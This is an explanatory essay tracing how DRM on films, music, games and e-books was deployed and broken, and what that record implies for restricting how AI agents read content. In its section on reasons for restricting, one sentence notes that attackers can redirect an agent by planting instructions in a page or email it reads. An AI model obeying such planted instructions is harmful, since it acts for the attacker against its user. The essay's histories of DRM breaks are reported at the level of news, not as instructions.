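# What the record of digital rights management says about restricting what AI agents may read

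## What is digital rights management, and how do AI agents read?

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that delivers content in a locked form and tries to limit what the recipient can do with it after unlocking. Film studios, record labels and publishers adopted it once their products became files, because a computer can copy a file perfectly at almost no cost. For example, DRM can make a rented film stop playing after two days or let an e-book open only on its buyer's devices.

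AI agents are a newer kind of recipient: software, built on an AI model, that fetches, reads and acts on material for a user or an organisation. An agent might compare insurance policies across a dozen websites, or search a company's contracts for renewal dates. Many content holders (those who publish or store material and want to decide who or what reads it) would like to stop some of this reading. Several of the tools and laws they have turned to come from DRM and share its basic difficulty, which is that the material has to stay readable to the people it is for.

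### From the encrypted file to the screen

Most commercial video streaming follows one pattern. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, 2023) compares Google's Widevine, Apple's FairPlay and Microsoft's PlayReady, the three systems that phones, tablets and laptops mostly rely on. Widevine is on some five billion devices. The three differ in detail, but Widevine's sequence of steps illustrates the general pattern.

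The distributor cuts the film into short segments at several resolutions and encrypts them, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can restore the picture. It puts the encrypted segments on ordinary delivery servers and the keys on a separate licence server.

When a subscriber presses play, the app downloads a list of the segments and passes a short identifying block to the content decryption module, a proprietary component on the subscriber's device. The module produces an encrypted licence request, which the app sends to the licence server. The server authenticates the player and returns an encrypted licence containing the key. The app passes the licence to the module but cannot open it. On better-protected devices, decryption happens in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor whose contents the device's other software is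 not supposed to reach. The decrypted pictures go to the video hardware and then to the screen.

Devices differ in how much of this work they do inside the trusted environment. At Widevine's top security level, the device both decrypts and processes the video there. At the middle level, only the decryption happens there. At the lowest level, for devices that lack the hardware, software does both.

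The licence sets the conditions of use. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026), the web standard through which browsers work with DRM systems, defines a licence as one or more keys and possibly information about how the player may use them. A key stops being usable when the licence expires or another condition fails, such as protection on the connection to the display. The standard also advises distributors to encrypt each resolution with its own key if the rules for them differ, so that a device can be allowed to play a lower resolution but not the highest. In Apple's system, if a rental expires during a film, the viewer can finish watching but can't start it again. Apple's licence server can also limit the number of simultaneous streams on an account by giving each device a slot, which lapses unless the app renews it.

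Digital rights management relies on contracts as well as technology. In *Testimony of Chris Cookson*, Cookson (2006), then chief technology officer of Warner Bros., described the bargain to a US Senate committee. A manufacturer that accepts the licence terms receives the keys to the scrambled content, and its products must follow the studios' rules. Otherwise, its products cannot play the content. The rules also bind viewers through the player.

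*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, lists what a DRM system must guarantee once the customer has the locked file and its licence. The customer must not be able to remove the encryption and send the file to someone else, clone the player to run on another machine, or separate the rules from the content. The player must also obey the rules. Cable and satellite television systems require much less. A subscription determines which channels a household can open, and the household is more or less free to use them as it likes.

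All of these guarantees have to hold against the customer, which makes DRM an odd use of encryption. When encryption protects a bank transfer, the sender and recipient are on the same side and only outsiders must be kept from reading the message. But streaming services send their content to devices that customers fully control, so, as Rafi and colleagues observe, the legitimate user is also a potential adversary. The customer's device must hold the key at least briefly to play a film, so much of DRM engineering is an effort to hide the key from the device's owner.

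### Opening a work and copying it

Lawyers sort these measures into two kinds. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026), a guide to the American statute, defines an access control as a measure that prevents unauthorised access to a work. A copy control protects the copyright owner's exclusive rights in the work, especially the right to reproduce it. Put loosely, an access control determines who can open a work, and a copy control limits what they can do with it once it is open. A password on a music service is an access control. A restriction that stops a reader from pasting paragraphs of an e-book into another document is a copy control. Getting past either kind is called circumvention, which is distinct from copying the work, although one often leads to the other.

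In practice, access controls and use controls overlap. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that the scheme on DVDs does both. *The Challenge of Digital Rights Management Technologies* (Cohen, 2003) points out that a scientific database provider can use DRM to prevent a researcher from copying data, extracting part of it or moving it to another device. But if the system also requires a key every time the researcher opens the database, every use becomes an act of access, even for someone who has paid. A content holder can therefore often control use by controlling access repeatedly.

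Neither kind of control extends past the screen or the loudspeaker. People can still copy content from what is shown or played, a gap known as the analog hole. In 2009 the Motion Picture Association of America, the big film studios' trade body, inadvertently demonstrated it in public. Teachers had asked the US copyright authorities for permission to copy clips from DVDs for use in class. The association replied with a video showing how to film a flat-screen television with a camcorder and argued that teachers should do that instead, as Boing Boing's *MPAA to teachers* (2009) reported. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposed the studios on this issue, took the demonstration as proof that any attempt to close the hole was futile, since a camera can record whatever a screen displays.

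The name comes from an older and narrower problem. In 2006 most households still had analog televisions, which could not decrypt anything, so a disc player or cable box had to send them an unscrambled signal that a recorder could also accept. Cookson stressed that this was not circumvention, because people were connecting legitimate equipment in a legitimate way. Encrypted links between player and display have since closed off many of those analog outputs. But the picture still has to leave the screen as light, and a computer has to form the image before displaying it. By 2018 DVD CCA and AACS LA, which license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, were opposing another request from educators. They argued that screen capture, software that records what a computer displays, already matched the quality of a DVD.

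### Four ways an AI agent takes in material

Screen capture is also one of four ways AI agents read. The four ways differ in what reaches the AI model and in who runs the software that collects it.

In the simplest arrangement, the AI company's server requests a web page from the site, much as a browser would, and passes the text to the model. The user's own computer never contacts the site. Some of these programs are crawlers, which collect many pages in advance, while others fetch a single page on demand to answer one user's question. OpenAI runs a crawler called GPTBot, which collects pages that can be used to train its models, and a separate program called ChatGPT-User, which visits a page when a user's question calls for it. Anthropic likewise keeps separate robots for developing its models, searching the web and retrieving pages at a user's direction. These programs normally arrive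 without the user's passwords, so they receive what the site shows to visitors who aren't logged in.

A browser agent reads the text and structure of a page that a browser has already loaded, including anything that appears only after the page's scripts have run or the user has logged in. The browser may be the user's own, running on their computer, in which case the site receives a visit from that person's connection and account. It may also run on the AI company's machines. Anthropic, for example, hosts browsers that its model Claude uses to complete tasks, and documents them separately from its crawlers. Even when the browser runs on the user's computer, the model usually runs in a data centre, so what the agent reads leaves that computer.

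A screen agent works from screenshots, so it does not need the page or file itself. Software on the device takes a screenshot, the model interprets it, and the software carries out the click or keystroke the model chooses, then takes another screenshot. This works with almost any program that displays something to a person, including a banking app or video call that gives the agent no other access. Either the user runs the software, or an AI company runs it on a remote computer used in place of the user's. Like the teachers' camcorder, the software records what is displayed, but it needs no camera.

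A workplace agent opens files or databases through a connector, a piece of software that passes the agent's requests to a document store, mailbox or customer database and returns the results. The organisation that owns the data normally decides which connectors to install and which account the agent uses, and the account's permissions determine what the connector returns. The AI model may belong to an outside supplier. Consumer products have similar features, such as OpenAI's "Actions", which let ChatGPT users reach outside applications. At work, though, the same organisation often holds the content and runs the agent, which is rare on the open web.

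### Reasons for restricting, and places to do it

Many of the disputes are about copyright and payment. A newspaper earns money from subscriptions and advertising, and an agent that reads an article and summarizes it for its user may bring in neither. Privacy is a separate concern, since people who accept that a doctor or an employer holds a record about them have not thereby agreed to let software read it and send it to another company. Security matters to anyone whose systems contain passwords or trade secrets, and agents add a further risk because an attacker can redirect an agent by planting instructions in a page or email that it reads. Governments and scientists also worry that an AI model could help an unskilled person use dangerous knowledge, such as detailed methods for making a pathogen spread more easily.

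How well a restriction must work depends heavily on which of these reasons is behind it. A publisher can tolerate some leakage as long as most readers pay, but a single leak of a medical record or a weapons design may do all the damage. A weapons design is easier to guard than a film, though, because far fewer people need to see it. Biddle and colleagues made the same distinction. They held that any widely distributed work will reach some users in a form that permits copying, but they expressly set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, which their holders do not give to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers.

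A content holder can restrict material in four ways. The lightest is an opt-out request that the reader's software may obey or ignore, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the pages a website's owner does not want automated visitors to fetch. The second is a check at the server, where the content holder's computer looks for a password, a payment, or signs that the visitor is a program, for instance, before sending the material. The third, the DRM approach, is a lock on the reader's device that is meant to control what happens to the material once it arrives. The fourth is to withhold the material by never publishing it, taking it down, or keeping it off any system that an agent can reach.

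Some newspaper paywalls send the text only after checking the reader's account, which makes them gates at the server. Others send the full article to everyone and cover it with a box asking for a subscription. The two look alike to a reader, but in the second case the article is already on the reader's machine.

### How firmly a restriction holds

Three grades are enough to sort restrictions by strength. An enforceable restriction holds even against a party unwilling to comply. A deterrent only makes it more expensive, more difficult or legally riskier for that party to break the restriction. A gesture works only on parties that are willing to comply.

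A measure with a lower grade can still be useful, and its designers may not have aimed for a higher one. Cookson was asking Congress to require that recording devices respect two markers in the video signal, and he told the senators that the markers were not meant to resist determined commercial pirates. They were meant to show normal consumers what was allowed, on the theory that most people who knew would comply. That aim is reasonable for selling films but would be a poor one for guarding a weapons design.

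Two questions determine where a measure falls on the scale. The first is who controls the machine that opens the content. The AI company controls it in a server fetch. The user controls it with a browser or screen agent, unless the AI company hosts the session, and the organisation or its suppliers usually control it with a workplace agent. Control can also change partway through. For example, a file behind a login is on the content holder's machine until the login succeeds, and on someone else's afterwards.

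The second question is what an unwilling party must do to get past the restriction. It may only have to ignore a line of text, or it may have to pay for a subscription, tamper with its own device, break into someone else's computer, or defeat encryption that nobody knows how to defeat. It also matters whether everyone has to repeat the work. If one skilled person can do it once and pass the result to the rest, the difficulty of the first attempt does little to stop the others.

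Whether a barrier stops an unwilling party also depends on who that party is. A large AI company with a legal department and a reputation to protect may stop at a barrier that an anonymous operator would bypass. With an agent, the company that built it may be willing to comply while the user directing it is not.

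## Why did DRM on films, music and books keep being broken?

DRM kept being broken mainly because it has to give the decryption key to the same customer it tries to restrict. The owner of a player can study it and run other software alongside it for as long as they like.

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, told TechNewsWorld in 2007 that trying to make digital copying impossible "is like trying to make water not wet". Sellers also cannot change the protection on copies they have already sold. A bank can quickly fix a weakness in its systems, but a studio cannot re-encrypt a disc that a customer has taken home. A break therefore tends to expose everything sold so far, even if the studio fixes the flaw in later copies.

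### DVDs and music watermarks

DVDs used an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System, which was meant to let licensed players decrypt and play films but not copy them, according to Kaplan (2000), the judge in the studios' later lawsuit over it, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*. In September 1999, about two and a half years after the first discs went on sale in the United States, Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, worked out how the scrambling operated. He and two others wrote a program that removed it, and he put the program on his website, according to Holland & Knight (2002), an American law firm.

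The code soon spread to other websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts. The studios sued people who distributed it and won, but they could not replace the scrambling because every DVD player already in people's homes depended on it. DVDs still sold extremely well.

Record labels had a different problem, since ordinary CDs were not encrypted and any computer could copy the music off them. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, hoped to add a watermark, which is a change to the audio that is too slight to hear but that a device can detect. SDMI apparently planned for its players to reject a watermarked song if someone had compressed it, as people did at the time to make music small enough to share online.

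In September 2000 SDMI released samples of six technologies, four of them watermarks, and gave the public about three weeks to defeat them. A team that included researchers from Princeton and Rice universities took part but turned down the prize money, which came with a confidentiality agreement. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, reports that the team defeated all four watermarks and that SDMI's online checker confirmed it. The team had less information than someone copying music in practice would have. Whether the altered songs still sounded good enough remained in dispute, though the team was confident it could improve them. It made less progress on the other two technologies, because the checker for one never worked and SDMI supplied no music for the other.

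SDMI's lawyer replied by letter in April 2001, warning that publication could lead to legal action, as Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reported. The team withheld its paper, then presented it at a security conference that August. By then SDMI's members had failed to agree on any of the technologies, and the consortium faded away.

### Blu-ray and a system designed to recover

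The studios learned from the DVD that they needed a way to recover after someone broke the encryption. AACS, the encryption system for the DVD's high-definition successors, HD DVD and Blu-ray, gave them one. If someone extracted the keys from one player, the licensing body could arrange for new discs to be unplayable with those keys, and everybody else's player would still work.

The system needed this defence within months. In December 2006 someone using the pseudonym Muslix64 showed that individual discs could be copied, and by late February 2007 a player's key was circulating online. AACS LA, the licensing body, blamed the makers of particular players and defended its design, Digital Trends reported. In April it announced that it had expired the keys of the affected software players and told customers to install an update. Corel, which published one of those players, warned that anyone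 who skipped the update could no longer play high-definition discs. An AACS LA spokesman said the group could fix future breaches the same way, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007).

The repaired discs were due in shops on May 22, 2007, but five days earlier a company based in Antigua updated its software to copy them. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the licensing body had blacklisted all the known ones. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, traced much of the industry's delay to its own contracts, which entitled player manufacturers to 90 days' notice before anyone blacklisted their keys, so that they could update their products. Pressing and shipping new discs took several more weeks.

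How well a system like this works depends mostly on how fast attackers and the industry move. *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (Princeton CITP, 2007) guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract keys from each updated player. If so, and if the industry always needed at least 90 days to respond, new discs would resist copying for at most 21 days out of every 111, or just under a fifth of the time. Each extracted key would also open every disc already sold. An attacker who keeps a key in reserve, as the Antiguan company did, cuts the 21 days to zero.

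The same author argued that the contest "inherently favors the attackers", because the software's makers have to invent a new disguise each time while the attackers keep their tools and experience. The licensing body could have moved faster by blacklisting players before their makers had updates ready, but then law-abiding owners couldn't have played their discs.

### The cable to the television

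Intel created High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) to encrypt video on the cable between a player and a screen, and to let each device check that the other has a licence. Its security depended on a single master key, from which a central authority generated the keys for individual devices.

In September 2010 an unknown person posted the HDCP master key online, and Intel soon confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone could then generate keys that licensed equipment would accept. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* concluded that HDCP was "a dead letter" as far as security went, and noted that researchers had predicted its total defeat as early as 2001.

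The leak of HDCP's master key changed very little for viewers. Intel told reporters that several hundred licensees would go on using HDCP and that it had legal remedies against anyone selling a device based on the leak, according to TechSpot. A report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) noted that exploiting the key seemed to require custom hardware, whereas the DVD break was a program that anyone could download. People who wanted to copy films also had less need to capture them from the cable, because they could already copy the discs. The industry replaced the protocol with HDCP version 2, which Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) describes as everything its predecessor was not.

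### Streaming up to 2026

A streaming service can respond to a break more easily than a disc publisher, because it can change its keys and software at any time and refuse a licence to a player it no longer trusts. Even so, researchers and pirates have repeatedly broken streaming DRM, most often the software-only protection that desktop browsers have mainly used.

In late December 2021 someone published code that downloaded high-definition video from Disney+, Amazon and Netflix. Most of the code had already been circulating, often in private groups, according to the piracy news site TorrentFreak (2022). The hosting site removed copies after the film industry complained. *Narrowbeer* (Roudot and Sabt, 2025) showed that a subscriber could obtain licences for Google's Widevine DRM that never expired, and that people with no subscription could then reuse them. Tests on real streaming services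 confirmed this.

Google released a new Widevine module for browsers that autumn. Axinom, which supplies DRM to streaming services, told customers in its *DRM Announcements* that the module would reach ordinary Chrome users from October 28, 2025, and that every earlier version would stop working on January 20, 2026. That left 84 days for the changeover, about as long as the notice period that had slowed the Blu-ray system. In August 2026, Roudot and Sabt (2026) presented an attack that turned any content Widevine protected in browsers into a playable file, on Windows and Linux.

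Hardware-backed DRM, in which an isolated part of the chip handles the keys, has a better record. Chrome 142 added it on Windows through Microsoft's PlayReady, but only for Windows 11 machines with suitable processors, so Jauch's *Hardware-backed DRM in Chrome on Windows* advised services to plan a fallback for other devices. A service with a fallback is only as well protected as that fallback, unless it reserves its best picture quality for devices with hardware-backed DRM.

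The hardware-backed tier has had failures too. In the summer of 2025 an anonymous account published PlayReady certificates, including some from this tier. Devices use these certificates to prove that they are approved players. Microsoft responded with a takedown notice, according to Red Hot Cyber's *PlayReady Certificate Leak Forces Microsoft to Step In to Protect Streaming* (2025).

In June 2026, Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues (2026) described in *Now Playing in Plaintext* how they had recovered decrypted sound from services including Spotify, Apple TV+ and Netflix, the last at its highest security levels. The hardware protected the keys, but the sound still had to leave it to reach the loudspeakers, so they could recover it without compromising a licence server or exploiting a programming error. The result covers only audio, because the protected path for video continues to the display.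 They had reported the problem in September 2025 and were still waiting for the vendors' response nine months later.

Two of the fixes that Ruytenberg and colleagues considered would make every audio device of the affected type now on the market obsolete. Other fixes would give owners less control over their computers. The music industry tried a crude version of this in 2005, when some of Sony BMG's audio CDs installed software on Windows computers without the owners' consent. The software restricted access to the disc, hid itself from the user and opened a security hole that malicious programs could exploit. Sony BMG later recalled the discs.

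### Books and the spread of copies

Books are easier to copy than films because the files are small and a reader can always photograph the page. E-book locks also failed early. In 2001 American prosecutors charged Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whose employer sold software that removed the restrictions from Adobe's e-books.

Once someone has removed the DRM from a book, others can copy it without having to remove the DRM again. Many of the books in shadow libraries (unauthorised online collections of books or papers) once carried DRM, and the libraries copy from one another. In November 2026 a federal judge in New York awarded thirteen publishers $19.5 million against one of them. Van der Sar reports in *Pirate Library WeLib Hit With $19.5m Default Judgment and Domain Takedown Order* that, according to the publishers' complaint, its operators built the site on code and books taken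 from an older shadow library. If so, they got those books without removing any DRM themselves.

### The Microsoft argument

In 2002 Biddle and colleagues, writing for themselves and not for Microsoft, had set out why this happens. They used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share content, from swapping discs with friends to file-sharing services, and they made three assumptions about it:

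1. Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if doing so is possible and interesting.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

The first assumption can hold even if most customers can't break the protection. An expert may break it, or a copy may leak before the publisher applies it. Under the other two assumptions, people who couldn't have removed the protection themselves then receive the unprotected copy and pass it on. The strength of the protection therefore matters little once an unprotected copy is circulating.

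Suppose a publisher sells a film to a million people, with a lock that stops all but one buyer in 10,000. A success rate of 99.99 percent is very good by most standards, but the remaining 100 buyers can still release an unprotected copy, and one copy is enough to spread the film across a file-sharing network.

Strengthening the lock helps less than one might expect. If each of *N* buyers independently has a probability *p* of releasing a copy, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the lock becomes a hundred times better, so that only one buyer in a million can defeat it, and everyone who can defeat it releases a copy, the chance of a release among a million buyers is still about 63 percent. To push that chance below 1 percent, the publisher would need a lock that no more than about one buyer in 100 million could defeat.

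Publishers are worse off than if buyers acted independently, because buyers share methods of breaking DRM as well as films. Biddle and colleagues called a system "break-once, break-everywhere" when an attack on one player works on all others of its type, and their main example was the DVD. A stronger design confines each break to one device, but a film copied from that device is still available to everybody.

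Their conclusion depended on how well the darknet worked. If it could deliver any work instantly to everyone who wanted it, even a sophisticated DRM system would be useless. If people could share only within small, isolated groups, even a weak system would be highly effective, because each group would need its own expert to break it. Real networks fall in between, and slow connections or poor search can give the publisher more time before copies spread.

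The paper therefore advised sellers facing competition from free copies to compete on convenience and price. A locked song is less useful than an unlocked one, so stronger security could drive paying customers away. According to the paper, companies that sell to other companies had less to fear, because corporations mostly try to stay within the law and police their own networks.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that sharing will stay easy. Biddle and colleagues conceded that legal pressure had worked against centralised services. Copyright holders had shut down the early music-download sites, and the courts had crippled Napster, the first big file-sharing service, by acting against its central index. Its successors looked decentralised, but a tiny fraction of users supplied most of the files and were easy targets. Biddle and colleagues argued that sharing would then retreat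 into groups of friends. Since most people belong to several groups, popular works would still spread between them, though more slowly and with less choice.

### Closing the analog hole

If some copies will always leak, a publisher might try to have recorders block copying and players block leaked copies. Most attempts to close the analog hole took this approach, which requires the makers of ordinary equipment to cooperate.

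The earliest version was Macrovision's copy-protected video signal, which film distributors used from the mid-1980s. It left the picture on a television intact but spoiled a recording made on a second cassette recorder. In 1998 Congress required new analog cassette recorders to respond to the signal, but the requirement did not cover computers. By 2002 people could record and share television programmes from a cable or satellite subscription with a video-capture card costing about $100.

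Television broadcasters had a related worry, because American stations transmitted digital programmes without encryption. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, approved a marker called the broadcast flag. Receivers made from July 2005 would have had to detect the flag and limit redistribution of the programme. Library groups and others sued, and in May 2005 a federal appeals court struck the rule down before it took effect. The judges held that Congress had given the FCC authority over transmissions but not over what a television set does with a programme after receiving it.

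In December of that year, members of the House of Representatives introduced the Digital Transition Content Security Act, which would have required most devices that turn analog video into digital files to look for two markers in the signal and follow their instructions. Cookson, of Warner Bros., defended these markers before the Senate in 2006. Congress never passed the bill.

Biddle and colleagues had already explained why they expected such schemes to fail. A recorder that checks for marks is worse for its owner than one that doesn't, so they thought few people would buy one unless the law forced them to. Every detector would also have to contain a secret, usually the same one, and someone would eventually extract it. Computer owners could replace detection software. Hardware detectors would be out of date within days of the secret getting out, but people expect to keep their equipment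 for years.

The studios got watermark detectors into players through licensing, without the legislation that had been thought necessary. From February 2012, manufacturers who wanted the keys to Blu-ray discs had to build players that detect an inaudible mark in the soundtrack. The mark is meant to survive even a camcorder recording made in a cinema, and a player that finds it on a home-made disc mutes the sound or stops. Verance, the company behind the mark, had absorbed the firm that Craver and colleagues identified as the probable developer of one of the SDMI watermarks. The check works on players that perform it, but a copy that stops on a licensed Blu-ray player will run on a laptop whose software doesn't look for the mark.

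### Ten readers instead of a million

Much of this changes when the material is a confidential report sent to ten people. If one person in 10,000 can break the same lock, the chance that any of the ten can is about one in a thousand. The Microsoft paper's first assumption holds only if the group is large enough to include an expert, and ten people are rarely enough. The second is also less likely to hold, since few outsiders may want the report. The third matters less, because a leak to a single competitor or journalist can do the damage.

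But the one-in-a-thousand figure covers only people who can remove the encryption. All ten recipients must be able to read the report, so any of them can photograph the screen. The main protection for a report like this is the choice of recipients and their reasons for keeping it to themselves.

Those reasons are stronger in a small group, where the sender knows everyone's name. The sender can also give each person a slightly different copy, a technique called fingerprinting, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source, though this can't undo the leak. Biddle and colleagues thought fingerprinting more practical than watermark detection, because only the publisher needs to know how to read the marks. They also noted that people who compare several copies can damage the marks, and that matching a mark to a person is a statistical judgement that leaves room for denial.

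The number of recipients is a poor guide to how secure a document is if the sender uses an off-the-shelf lock. A report sent to ten people in a popular e-book format has the same protection as millions of novels. If somebody has already written a program that removes that protection, none of the ten needs any expertise. The risk depends on how many people have had a reason to attack that type of lock, even if few people have received the document.

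A short useful life can also protect material that reaches a mass audience. Satellite broadcasters sent the same key to up to millions of homes but changed it every few seconds, so a stolen key was of little use unless it spread almost at once. Live prices and sports results are similar, because even a perfect copy may be worthless by the time it arrives.

The Microsoft argument applies only partly to AI agents. An agent that reads a page for its user doesn't need a clean copy from the darknet, because the user can already open the page. So a restriction on agents can fail even if no copy ever circulates and only ten people have access. One of the ten may ask an agent to summarize a report without thinking of it as copying, and the report may then pass to the company that runs the model.

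## What has DRM achieved where it held for a time?

Where DRM has worked, it has mostly worked by delaying copying. Games and films earn much of their money soon after release, so DRM that is broken after three months may already have served its purpose. The best measurements of this effect come from PC games. In recorded music, by contrast, digital sales rose after the labels removed DRM.

### Twelve weeks for a PC game

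Denuvo is software that publishers add to PC games to make it harder to remove the check that a player has a paid copy. Publishers pay for it by subscription, so it costs more the longer a game uses it. Many quietly remove it a couple of months after launch, according to *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* (McNally, 2026). In a recent example, the James Bond game *007 First Light* dropped Denuvo after two months from the version sold on Steam, the main online shop for PC games (TechSpot, *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version*, 2026).

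William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated what the delay is worth by studying 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Most games have no public sales figures, so he used the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of players to infer how sales changed, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

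Volckmann then used the date each game's first crack appeared (a crack is an altered copy that runs without the check). This works only if the games that were cracked early weren't already different from the rest, for example because pirates targeted the most popular ones first. He found no features that predicted a fast crack, and TechSpot reported that popularity, price and genre made no difference. He could therefore treat the timing as random and the drop in sales that followed as the effect of the crack.

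A crack cut a game's revenue by about 19 percent in each week after it appeared, so the total loss depended on how much revenue was still to come. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), a game cracked in its release week lost about 20 percent of its total revenue, one cracked after six weeks lost 5 percent, and one cracked after twelve weeks lost almost nothing. If the weekly loss is roughly constant, the six-week figure implies that only about a quarter of a typical game's revenue arrives after the sixth week.

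heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* quotes Volckmann as concluding that publishers had little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. Press accounts differ on what his overall average measures. TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected around 15 percent of total revenue across the games studied, while heise online gives 15 percent as the shortfall of cracked games over their first twelve weeks.

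All 86 games had Denuvo, so the study estimates what a publisher loses when the protection fails. It can't show how many people never bought a game because it had Denuvo. There may be some, since players complain that it slows their games, and a Rotterdam School of Management study mentioned in RSM's *PC-Spiele werden wegen Denuvo-Einsatz abgewertet* suggested that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than games without it. The estimate is also based on reviews and player counts, which are only a stand-in for sales.

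### Denuvo in 2026

The delay has since shrunk. In 2026 HotHardware, a technology news site, described reports that people could crack or bypass every single-player game Denuvo had protected, apart from virtual-reality titles, in some cases within hours of release. Someone bypassed the protection on Capcom's *Pragmata* two days before its release, according to the games site Outlook Respawn. Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, said it was already working on updated versions, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*. In September Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker over 26 games. Tagliaferri's *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* (2026) reports that one group that had been releasing bypasses shut down after the lawsuit, but that cracks kept coming.

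Volckmann estimates that a publisher whose game is cracked on launch day stands to lose about a fifth of its revenue. The loss in 2026 may be smaller because the first wave of bypasses required players to weaken the security of their own computers, and McNally writes that only some players took that risk. Volckmann's data covered ordinary cracks, which don't require players to do that.

Denuvo has had a run of failures before. Schneier (2017) recorded one in October 2017, in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, but Volckmann found that the protection usually survived its first twelve weeks over the whole period to 2022.

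AI agents could shorten the delay further, since they can do some of the work of reverse engineering (figuring out how a finished program operates). Quarkslab, a security firm, tested this in 2026 after a customer told it that AI had made obfuscation (deliberately tangled code) pointless. Over a couple of weeks, it gave agents a series of programs, each better protected than the last, and asked them to recover text hidden inside. It concluded that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either", and described three ways its experiment had broken down.

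That test did not involve a commercial DRM system or measure how long one lasted. Accounts of the Denuvo bypasses credit a new technique and one unusually productive cracker. None of this shows how much sooner, if at all, attackers break a protection when they use AI.

### What happened when the labels dropped their locks

In April 2007 EMI, then one of the four major record companies, announced that it would sell its entire catalogue online without DRM. Many people took the announcement for an April Fool's joke. The other three majors, Sony, Universal and Warner, did not fully follow until April 2009.

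Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used this two-year gap as a natural experiment. She collected monthly American sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before EMI's decision. She compared the change in EMI's digital sales after April 2007 with the change at the three labels that still had DRM. Anything that affected all four labels, such as the growth of online music shops, largely cancels out. She also controlled for differences between albums and for how well each was selling on CD.

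Removing DRM raised digital music sales by about 10 percent. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2016) reports a 40 percent gain for lower-selling albums and no benefit for the best sellers. The earlier working paper reported a 30 percent gain for albums that sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years.

Zhang argues that people bought obscure music after friends shared it with them, which DRM had made difficult. Famous artists had less to gain because listeners already knew them from the radio. To test whether unlocked files sold better only because they played on more devices, she looked at artists who had recorded for both EMI and another label. Their less popular albums on the other label also sold better, even though those albums still had DRM, which is hard to explain unless people were discovering the artists.

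The evidence is weaker for albums that had sold more than a million copies. The working paper's estimate for them is compatible with anything from a fall of about 32 percent to a rise of about 23 percent, so dropping DRM might have reduced sales of EMI's hits. This matters for revenue because fewer than a tenth of the albums passed a million copies, but they made up 69 percent of all sales, while the nearly half that sold under 50,000 made up 2 percent. By Zhang's rough calculation, EMI gained about $8 million.

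The private equity firm Terra Firma bought EMI in 2007, and anything the new owner did to raise sales could look like an effect of dropping DRM. The comparison between EMI's large and small sellers is less affected by this problem, because both had the same owner.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Volckmann measured a lock that kept free copies away for weeks, but the music locks caused no such delay because the same songs were on sale on unencrypted CDs. Barney Wragg, who ran EMI's digital operations, told Zhang that no form of DRM had ever protected against "flagrant piracy" and that it was making music cumbersome to use. EMI therefore gave up very little protection when it dropped DRM. A game publisher that drops Denuvo on launch day gives up much more, at least when Denuvo is working.

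### Conditions under which protection lasted

How long a product's DRM must last depends largely on how quickly the product loses value. Games are the clearest case, but Halderman and Felten made a similar point about music in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*. They expected a record label to earn nearly all its revenue from a disc within three years of the customer buying it, so copy-protection software could switch itself off after a set date at almost no cost to the label.

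DRM lasts longer on hardware that the seller controls. A games console is built to run only software that its manufacturer has approved, whereas a PC runs whatever its owner installs. Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006, and pirating its games did not become practical until the summer of 2010. Few PC games have resisted piracy for that long. The manufacturer can also block consoles from online play if it catches them running altered software.

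Online play protects a game better than either the lock or the hardware, because part of the product stays on the seller's machines. A cracked copy of a multiplayer game includes the characters and maps but not access to the publisher's server, which matches players with opponents. The reported collapse of Denuvo concerned single-player games, which can run entirely on the player's computer.

Sellers also need a way to repair a broken lock, and customers have to accept the repair. Halderman and Felten observed that people welcome updates that make software safer or more useful but resist ones that only tighten restrictions. A seller can block access until the customer updates, but if the customer already owns the disc, this gives them another reason to remove the software. A streaming service can enforce updates more easily, because it can refuse licences to outdated players.

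Streaming combines most of these advantages. Copies of new series leak routinely, yet Netflix reported more than 300 million paid memberships at the end of 2024. Many households find the monthly fee worthwhile because a subscription gives them a large catalogue that works on the television and the next episode the day it comes out, while a pirated file gives them only one episode.

Some of the most profitable protection works without DRM. In 2023 Netflix began stopping people in different households from sharing one account, a rule it could enforce from its own servers. It added about 30 million members that year, compared with about 9 million the year before. Netflix had also introduced a cheaper plan with advertising in late 2022, so not all of the growth can be attributed to the new rule.

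DRM's contribution to streaming's success is hard to measure, because studios generally insist on DRM and few large services without it exist for comparison. Music comes closest to a test. The major labels have sold downloads without DRM since 2009, so an unprotected copy of almost any popular song is easy to find, yet hundreds of millions of people still pay for music subscriptions. For these subscribers, DRM plays a modest role, mostly enforcing the terms of the subscription. Songs saved for offline listening stop playing when payments stop, and ordinary subscribers have little reason to break the DRM when they can resubscribe in a minute.

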